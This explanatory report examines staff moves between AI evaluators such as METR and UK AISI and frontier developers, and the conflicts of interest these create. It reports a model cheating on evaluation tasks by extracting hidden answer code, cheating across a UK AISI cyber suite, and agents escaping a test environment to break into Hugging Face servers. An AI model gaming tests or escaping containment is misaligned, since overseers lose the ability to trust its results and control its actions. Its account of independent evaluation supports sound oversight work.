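# Staff moves between third-party AI evaluators and the developers they assess

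## What is a third-party AI evaluator, and when does a job move create a conflict of interest?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test the models of companies they do not belong to, and publish what they find or pass it to governments. They mostly study frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An evaluator might test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether it could do AI research without people, or whether it would act against its operators' wishes and hide it.

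Few people know how to run such tests, and developers employ many of them. Researchers move in both directions between evaluators and developers. Such movement between overseers and the firms they oversee is known as the revolving door. A move can leave a researcher with a tie to a company whose model they have to judge, though it is not evidence that anyone's findings are biased. How much the tie matters depends on how much of the judging individuals do.

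### Who tests frontier models from outside

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Donations fund METR, and it has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it significant free access to their models.

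Apollo Research focuses on scheming, its word for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their makers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025 and is now a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It also sells a tool for monitoring AI coding agents. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its clients generally pay a market rate.

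The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. Some of its leaders used to run teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It also announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White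 House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### How an evaluation runs, and what staff decide

Most of the examples here come from METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic because METR documents its procedures in detail. This doesn't mean its staff are more exposed to conflicts of interest than staff at other evaluators.

Anyone can test a model once it is public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran with no involvement from their makers. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator needs the developer's consent, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), and answers to a questionnaire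 about its safety claims.

An evaluator's staff decide what to ask a developer for and when an answer is good enough. The clearest example is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep its real reasons out of the text. METR asked for details, and Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone at METR had to decide that the first reply was not enough, and if they had accepted it, readers of the finished review could not have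 known. METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. By publication it had been able to interview only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency. Whether one interview is enough is also a matter of judgment.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who hold such opinions. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This protects the developer and limits leaks, but it also leaves few colleagues able to question those researchers' judgments.

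The team then chooses what to test. For Sol, METR used its own suite of software tasks and focused much more on what the model could do than on what it was inclined to do, because it thought capability was still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. A team that thought inclination mattered more would have written a different report. A team may also decide to leave a test out. During the 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the automated checks that watch for misbehaviour, on a METR dataset of bad behaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it concluded that the behaviours did not match closely enough for the test to be very informative. That may well have been right, but METR decided partly in conversation with the people whose monitors would have been tested. Government evaluators also have to judge when a model needs testing again, and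 UK AISI's listed triggers include significant updates and new tools such as web search.

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. In a process called elicitation, evaluators write prompts, supply tools and build a scaffold, the software that lets a model act over many steps, until they think they have seen the best it can do. In the 2025 review, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote across 1,000 attempts, could get the model through many hour-long software tasks reliably, though it did not think this made the model dangerous. Someone has to decide how many days and how much computing to spend before stopping. A half-hearted effort is probably hardest to spot from outside at this stage, because a low score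 can result from either a weak test or a weak model.

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a result can depend on interpretation. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

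The same set of runs supports three readings, the highest more than twenty times the lowest. METR called none of them robust but published all three, so readers can at least see where they diverge. It then used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. In July 2026, UK AISI also reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

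When an evaluator has seen confidential material, it and the developer must settle what the public may read. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its sabotage report. METR considered how much Anthropic was cutting, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether anything missing bore on METR's own disagreements. It found the cuts reasonable overall and got Anthropic to add a summary of some withheld evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Whether a balance is fair is a matter of judgment, and a reviewer who knows from experience how damaging a leak can be to a developer may judge it differently from one who has never worked for a developer, even if both act in good faith.

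The last stage is wording the conclusion, where small choices matter a lot. In spring 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based its view of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, in which the lowest available answer to the key question was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reached two conclusions, either of which could have been the headline: the risk was very low, as Anthropic claimed, but the report's evidence was inadequate to establish that. METR based its own view of the risk on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of trouble.

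METR also grades each disagreement as minor, significant or critical, where critical means severe enough to probably affect the key conclusion. It graded none as critical here, but wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have graded some disagreements as critical.

Developers see these judgements before the public does. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, one on the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original to readers. In the 2025 review, an earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had fixed things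 in between. Readers can't tell from the counts alone whether the review was working or soft, since either should produce a drop like that.

### What counts as a conflict

*Conflicts of interest*, from Britain's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has a definition that fits third-party AI evaluation well. A conflict exists when someone's ability to exercise judgement in one role "is, could be, or is seen to be impaired" by another role or relationship. A person can therefore have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong and without their judgement having suffered.

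The words "seen to be" introduce a distinction auditors have long made between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Evaluators are independent in fact if they are free of influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all their ties would think so. Open Government Partnership's *IRM Conflict of Interest Policy 2017* (2017), written for researchers who assess governments' reform promises, has a similar test, under which a perceived conflict arises where a third party could form the view that a researcher's job, role or private interest might improperly influence the work. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A scrupulous tester whose husband works for the developer may be independent in fact but not in appearance, while a tester who secretly longs for a job there appears independent but is not.

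Equity means shares, options or other ownership rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. It is the easiest interest to write a rule about, because a person either holds it or does not. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists* treats stocks or shares in a company named in an application as a conflict, whatever the holder's motives.

Recusal means taking no part in a particular assessment because of a conflict of interest. It is usually the strongest of several remedies. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has described remedies ranging from telling the other approvers about the tie, to bringing in an independent reviewer, to full recusal. It says the choice depends partly on how intense the conflict is and whether anyone else can do the work. Apollo recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. A cooling-off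 period is a fixed time that must pass between assessing a company and working for it, in either order.

### Four ties a researcher can have

A former job is the most visible tie because it is on the person's CV. It can leave them with loyalty to the developer or a grudge against it, along with knowledge of its systems that an evaluator badly needs. Retained equity often comes from a former job but is a separate tie, because someone can leave with no shares or sell them, and someone who never worked at the company can own some. A hoped-for job may leave no record until there is an application or an offer. Personal relationships, such as those with a partner, a close friend or a former manager, can exist without a job move, but moves create many of them because colleagues scatter across a small field.

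A job move creates a conflict of interest when it leaves someone with one of these ties to a company, or the promise of one, and they still have a say in assessing that company. A colleague who makes the same move but works only on other things has no such conflict.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher named Mara joins an evaluator straight from university and helps test a new model from a developer called Northlake. She has no tie to the company. A year later, a Northlake recruiter writes to her, and she replies that she would be interested after the summer. She now has a tie to Northlake, the job she hopes to get, and that same week she has to decide whether the model's cheating attempts count as failures.

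She takes the job and returns to the evaluator two years later. She owns Northlake shares she cannot yet sell, her partner still works there, and her old manager has a standing offer to take her back, which she half intends to accept. When the evaluator receives the next Northlake model, she has all four ties, and she also understands how the company trains its models better than anyone else on the team.

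Suppose the evaluator recuses her from assessing Northlake and assigns her to a rival developer's model. She has never worked for the rival, owns none of its shares, wants no job there and knows nobody on its staff. But a harsh report on the rival might raise the value of her Northlake shares, and a rule limited to ties with the company under test would not cover this conflict.

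## Which evaluator staff have gone to work for frontier developers?

At least five people who worked at METR or at the British or American government institutes later took a job or a board seat at a frontier developer, four at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Nobody keeps a public register of such moves. These five are known because the person, an employer, a training programme or a news outlet wrote about the move, and there are almost certainly others.

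| Person | Work at the evaluator | Developer and role | Date of move | Public statement on recusal or handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | US institute: head of AI safety, then senior technical adviser; designed and ran model tests | OpenAI Foundation: board member | September 2026 | Recusal from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US institute: founding director; oversaw testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic: Head of Beneficial Deployments | After February 2025 | None known |
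| Tomek Korbak | UK AISI: AI control and safety cases | OpenAI: monitoring AI agents, until his dismissal in October 2026 | Not public | None known |
| Ollie Matthews | UK AISI: Control team | OpenAI: Alignment team | Not public | None known |
| Thomas Kwa | METR: technical staff; time horizons | OpenAI: measuring how far AI speeds up AI research | Between late August and November 2026 | None in his announcement |

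Only Christiano's move came with a public statement about recusal. The others may also have stepped back from some work, since an evaluator can take someone off a project without announcing it. The public accounts don't list the assessments each person worked on, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether any of them assessed the company that later hired them, and so whether the move created a conflict of interest.

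### The American institute

Christiano's position resembles Mara's in the hypothetical Northlake case. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job there was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities of national security concern.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. It described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI, so he was keeping that job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

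He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee has the formal power to halt a model's release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. A reader quoted the passage on this power in the discussion under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Christiano now advises an agency that tests OpenAI's models and sits on a committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing them. Both are oversight roles, and their aims may often agree. But the Foundation also holds a significant equity stake in OpenAI, so the organisation he helps to govern gains when the company does well.

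According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, as a senior technical adviser, from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. If the recusal covered only OpenAI, he could still test Anthropic's or Google's models while helping to govern their competitor. The broader recusal also removes an experienced tester from CAISI's evaluations. The footnote gives no start date, so it is unclear whether he had already stepped back while he and OpenAI were discussing the seat.

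When a reader asked about shares, Christiano replied that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still had none. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021. The reader had described the agreement as a secret, lifelong promise not to disparage the company or interfere with its business relationships. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that description.

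In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Some colleagues were still unhappy. One commenter, who had also had ties to OpenAI, took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay fully independent. Neither commenter offered evidence about the tests Christiano had run for the government.

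Kelly ran the American institute for its first year. Under her, it reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in February that she was leaving. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* now lists her as Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic but gives no starting date, so the length of the gap between the two jobs is unclear.

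A director in her position can affect a developer without scoring its models, by influencing what the developer has to hand over and when. The agreements date from August 2024, about five months before she left, and nothing public suggests that she was discussing a job with Anthropic then. When she left, a new president had just taken office and the institute's future was in doubt, which gave her an obvious reason to leave that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

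### The British institute

Two researchers went from UK AISI to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak writes in a short biography on the website of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, that he worked at UK AISI and Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. At UK AISI he worked on AI control (the study of how to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to) and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). At OpenAI he worked on monitoring AI agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Matthews was on UK AISI's Control team and is now on OpenAI's Alignment team, according to a MATS biography.

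The subjects are close enough that both men could continue much the same research. But they may never have assessed OpenAI, since neither biography mentions testing a particular OpenAI model, and much control research develops general methods without evaluating any company.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues for what it called a breach of trust. The dismissals followed an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a marketplace for AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied that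 the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not said what information it had in mind. If Korbak's account is correct, a former government evaluator had become one of the people at OpenAI who dealt with another evaluator. OpenAI's complaint concerned his dealings with that evaluator, whereas critics of such moves mostly worry that evaluators will go easy on a future employer.

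Other senior people left UK AISI without going to a developer. Geoffrey Irving, a research director, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start an alignment research nonprofit. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became interim director general for AI in its parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A list of only the moves to developers omits such people and can make those moves look more common than they are.

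### METR

Kwa explained his move more fully than the others, publishing a list of his opinions the day before he started at OpenAI. METR's *Thomas Kwa* gives his earlier career as a period at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and research through MATS on how models work internally. He then spent about 1.7 years at METR, where he was a lead author of the research that introduced the organisation's main measure, the time horizon.

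OpenAI recruited Kwa to measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He wrote that he wanted to tell the world whether this was imminent, and that he could model it better from inside OpenAI. He later added that METR had seemed short of data, that he had been unproductive there for personal reasons, and that he expected to learn something from working in industry. He said money was not the largest factor. If lack of data is a common reason for leaving, evaluators with better access to developers' internal information might keep more of their staff.

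In his list, he criticized OpenAI, his new employer, as lacking the strategic awareness and thoughtfulness to build superintelligent AI responsibly. He also thought GPT-5.6 should have counted as "High" for self-improvement under OpenAI's safety framework, one level below "Critical". A model reaches "High" when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would.

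Kwa said he was putting these opinions on record because they might be difficult to express later, or he might change his mind. The list is a useful baseline for comparison with what he writes after a year at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about his work at METR, because he wrote it after he had the job, when criticising OpenAI could no longer lose him the offer.

Checking for a conflict of interest requires knowing when the hiring began. Kwa mentioned seven interviews and a hiring manager he already knew, but in his announcement he did not say when the interviews took place, which assessments he was working on at the time, or whether METR took him off anything involving OpenAI. METR may well have done so. He did disclose that his offer letter referred to internal agreements he could not read before signing, including OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. He had not signed any agreement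 barring him from criticising the company.

Several people urged Kwa to leave OpenAI, mainly because they feared that a good model of self-improvement would help the company speed up self-improvement. The argument continued in the comments under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Most of it was about whether safety researchers should work for developers at all, a separate question from whether METR's findings were sound.

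### How common are such moves?

A useful rate would divide the number of people who left an evaluator for a developer by the person-years worked at the evaluator over the same period. Someone who works there from January to the end of June contributes half a person-year. If the evaluator is growing quickly, dividing by this year's headcount instead would make last year's departures look rarer than they were.

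METR is the only one of these evaluators whose rate of technical staff leaving for developers can be estimated, even roughly. It listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting leadership, operations and policy staff. Kwa is the only technical employee publicly known to have left for a developer in the previous year. If METR averaged about 25 technical staff over that year, that is a rate of 4% a year. With an average of 20, it would be 5%.

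One departure is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If Kwa's was the only such departure, and if these departures are independent and occur at a steady rate, then one case in 25 person-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 22% a year (95% confidence interval).

Kwa may not have been the only METR technical employee to join a developer that year. METR has web pages for at least three other former technical staff, including a threat modelling researcher, and for a former member of its policy staff. The pages confirm that these people are no longer affiliated with METR but give neither a leaving date nor a next employer. If all three technical employees had gone to developers in the same year as Kwa, the rate would be 16%. There is no sign that they did, and some may have left years earlier, but the figure shows how much a few unrecorded moves could change the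 rate. METR's page for a former operations employee lists Anthropic among their employers but gives no dates, so that job could have come before METR.

A second measure would be the share of all leavers who go to developers, which would show whether developers are the usual next step or one destination among many. Kwa and the three other former technical staff make four known leavers, only one of whom has a public destination. The share among these four could therefore be anything from a quarter to all of them. This range doesn't account for leavers who have no page.

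Even less information is public about the other evaluators. The two known moves from UK AISI have no public dates, so they can't be assigned to a year. Apollo Research's website lists current staff but not former staff. None of the five confirmed cases is from Apollo or from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, but there may be unconfirmed moves from either.

Someone with time could build a better count from the author lists of evaluators' papers, which show who contributed in a given year. Authors' personal pages often show where they work now. This method would miss people who do not publish, including many who negotiate access or run operations. It would also include outside collaborators who were never on staff, so each name would need checking with the person or the evaluator.

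The known cases also overrepresent people whose moves attract publicity. Two of the five held the top post or another very senior one at the American institute, where appointments and departures at that level make news. Kwa chose to write publicly, and Korbak's dismissal became a public dispute. A junior tester who changes employer without any announcement is much harder to find, even though that person may have had more say over a particular result than the director did. The difference between OpenAI's four cases and Anthropic's one could also reflect publicity as much as hiring.

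### The argument over who drains the field

Staff moves have also led to argument over whether developers, particularly Anthropic, have taken too much of the field's talent. In an online discussion held while Kwa was still at METR, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, defended the organisation against the charge that it had used up a lot of the AI safety community's resources. She estimated that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before METR hired them, and said she tracked this because she did not want to pull people away from other good work.

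Another participant disagreed, saying he recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. He thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time contributors, which was not what she had meant by full-time technical work. She had already accepted that her original wording was an overstatement and narrowed it.

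She then contrasted METR with Anthropic. From memory, she named 30 Anthropic employees who had already spent years on technical safety. By her account, 21 had previously worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine in academia or at nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the names, and thought there were probably about 30 more people who were less certain or less clear-cut. One participant agreed with the comparison and wrote that Anthropic had had a "massive negative" effect on the supply of technical safety researchers outside it. He thought Google DeepMind's effect was moderate, and partly offset because many of its people preferred to live in London.

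Others questioned whether technical researchers were the right people to count. One argued that the field had a greater shortage of generalists, founders and good communicators, and that more talented people had gone to METR and Apollo than anywhere except the developers. Barnes pointed out that UK AISI was much larger than either.

Barnes had an interest in the answer because she was defending METR's hiring, and her list, made from memory, may be incomplete or inaccurate. But the gap between two or three people at METR and 30 at Anthropic is so large that many errors would not close it. Her list supports the claim that Anthropic has gathered a large group of experienced safety researchers, but gives much less support to the idea that it has hired away much of the evaluators' staff. Most of the people she named had come from other developers, and she did not say whether any of the nine from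 academia and nonprofits had worked for an evaluator.

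## Which developer staff have gone to work for evaluators?

At least ten people have moved from a frontier developer to an organisation that tests frontier models or works on how others should test them. They include METR's founder and two of the most senior technical people UK AISI has had. As with moves to developers, the true number is probably higher.

| Person | Came from | Evaluator and role | When |
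|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center; later head of AI safety at the US institute | Left OpenAI in 2021 |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | Led the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, now METR | By 2022 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AISI: research director, then chief scientist | Joined December 2023, started April 2024 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI: chief technology officer | By 2024 |
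| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | UK AISI: AI control and safety cases | By 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Founded AVERI, which promotes outside audits | Left OpenAI in October 2024 |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR: technical staff | 2025 |
| Rif A. Saurous | Google | METR: technical staff | By September 2026 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | Left Anthropic in late August 2026 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | METR: technical staff | By September 2026 |

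### The founding generation

METR grew out of a move like this. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, and Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led its evaluations team, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Updates* describes 2023 as the organisation's first full year of operation. In April 2024 Emma Abele became METR's executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. Barnes still helps to assess developers and is one of three contributors to an October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report.

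In 2022, an evaluator that refused to hire former developer staff would have struggled to find anyone who knew how to test a frontier model.

The British government recruited from the same places. Leung had led governance work at OpenAI. Irving came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined in December 2023 and officially started the following April, after some family travel and mathematics. The gap may have worked a little like a cooling-off period, though he doesn't describe it as one. At the institute he helped start a team on safety cases and advised on other work, including how to draw out a model's full abilities in a test. He doesn't mention whether he recused himself from any work on DeepMind's models.

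Brundage's case is a little different because AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues for independent audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. Any tie he still has to OpenAI could affect the standards AVERI recommends, but not a finding about a particular model.

Because the field is small, staff at evaluators and developers can have ties that would not appear on a CV. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper about having AI systems debate each other. Six years later Irving was a research director at the British institute, Christiano was head of AI safety at the American one, and Amodei was running Anthropic, whose models both institutes tested. A rule against assessing a former co-author's company would have barred Irving and Christiano from assessing Anthropic.

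Christiano and Korbak have moved in both directions. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining UK AISI, then left UK AISI for a job at a rival developer. Recusing him from work on Anthropic would have addressed only the earlier conflict of interest.

An evaluator can hire someone from a developer without assigning them to assess that developer. Saurous's earliest credited work in METR's *Notes*, from September 2026, is about a monitor that METR uses to make its own tests safer. Cunningham, an economist, has written there about whether AI is speeding up discoveries and AI research. OpenAI has a lot at stake in that question, but the notes he worked on use public data, surveys of possible measures and economic models, and none is an assessment of OpenAI.

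### Benton and Engels join METR

In September 2026, two safety researchers announced within days of each other that they were joining METR. Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic. Engels had been on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, where, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he worked on post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text) and on stress-testing alignment. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both said they would investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions, and that both wanted companies to be more open about such incidents.

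Benton explained his departure earlier than planned, after another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of moving too quickly. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too great. He thought AI agents smarter than any human might exist within a couple of years, and that humanity might not survive.

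He thought that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He expected the technology for this to be achievable, but saw too little political will and a risk that companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to restrain themselves together. He was pessimistic about political will as long as nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He went to METR partly to give outsiders a clearer view and to show that independent checks are possible.

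None of this is a complaint about how Anthropic treated him, and Benton wrote that the problem was not about one company. But he also wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. If METR ever investigates an incident at Anthropic, it may have to judge how much luck limited the damage, and Benton has already given his general opinion in public.

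Engels also left with a warning, saying that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Both men had therefore publicly expressed worry about where the developers were heading before they joined METR, which someone checking only for leniency towards a former employer would miss.

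METR was already assessing Anthropic when Benton left. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its employees. Benton still worked at Anthropic for roughly the first two weeks of that period, and by 11 September he had arranged to join METR. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

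It is not publicly clear whether METR kept Benton off this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists no individual authors in its citation, only the organisation. The other Anthropic review that autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not list him as a contributor. The descriptions of METR's research notes from September to mid-November name neither Benton nor Engels, and it is unclear what either man worked on first.

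METR commits to disclosing, in its assessments of companies, any conflict it has not mitigated. But recusal is a form of mitigation, so if Benton had recused himself from a report, METR could fully comply with its policy without mentioning him. Readers would then not learn that anyone had considered whether he had a conflict.

The question had hardly come up for Engels, because the assessments METR listed between September and early November concerned Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google DeepMind.

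Keeping Benton away from Anthropic would have had a drawback. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Benton had led a team at Anthropic until August, so he might have been very useful in that discussion. He might also have ended up interviewing former colleagues or judging their answers.

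### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Barnes and Christiano both left OpenAI after signing an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a promise is awkward for an evaluator, because an honest report may need to be critical.

Barnes wrote in an online comment that she had signed what she called the "secret general release" on leaving OpenAI. She recalled assuming at the time that the clause could not cover true and reasonable statements, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue her over one. More recent legal advice suggested to her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions.

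She thought the signature had probably also affected her because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed, so that developers would trust her with confidential information. Evaluators probably face more of this pressure than most former employees, since developers may not give access to unreleased models to an evaluator they don't trust.

The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel equity they had already earned, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Barnes received an email saying that OpenAI would release her from that clause and from a non-solicitation clause, which usually restricts recruiting former colleagues. Some other people were released from the rest of the agreement too, but she was not. OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" similar provisions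 in other documents she had signed.

Barnes pointed out that, under the original agreement, any change has to be in writing and signed by both parties, so the legal status of an informal email is unclear. OpenAI would probably struggle to sue her after sending it, and she thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be against the company's interests anyway. A signed release would still have been better for METR, because its readers would not have had to trust the company's intentions.

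Barnes was very confident that Chris Painter, now METR's president, had never had a non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI.

Barnes thought other pressures did more to stop researchers, herself included, from criticising developers openly. Confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Developers can also put informal pressure on critics by becoming less keen to collaborate, enforcing confidentiality more strictly, or making life harder for critics' friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

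This is one person's memory of her own motives, and she has an interest in METR's reputation, so it can't establish that the clause never led anyone to soften a sentence in a METR report. But if she is right about the other pressures, releasing people from the clause removed a fairly small part of what holds them back.

### Which ties end on departure, and which last

When an employee leaves a developer, their salary and their manager's authority over them end, and they usually lose any shares they have not yet earned. Most other ties last longer, and how long depends partly on the developer.

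Staff who leave a developer with equity keep a financial stake in it until they can dispose of the shares. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, but said she would have sold sooner if OpenAI had offered more than occasional chances to sell. The company did not let her donate the shares, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of what she had. The pledge cut her personal stake to a fifth, though she might still have cared how much the charities received.

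Her comment is undated, and she says only that she sold "last year". She also mentions OpenAI's release email, and OpenAI began releasing people in May 2024, so she must have sold in 2023 or later. She may therefore still have owned shares when her team tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Her case shows that an evaluator who wants to sell may have to wait, but it is not evidence that the tests were lenient.

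Benton's essay doesn't mention Anthropic shares or recusal. He may have sold or given up any shares he had, as International Business Times reported Coxon had done on resigning. If he kept some, the timing was awkward, because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR published its assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which would also apply to former employees.

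Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was using noncompete clauses of six to twelve months to stop some researchers from joining rival firms. A nonprofit evaluator is not an obvious rival, and there is no public sign that such a clause delayed Engels. If a developer did apply one to an evaluator's new recruit, it would act as a cooling-off period, even though the developer had applied it for commercial reasons.

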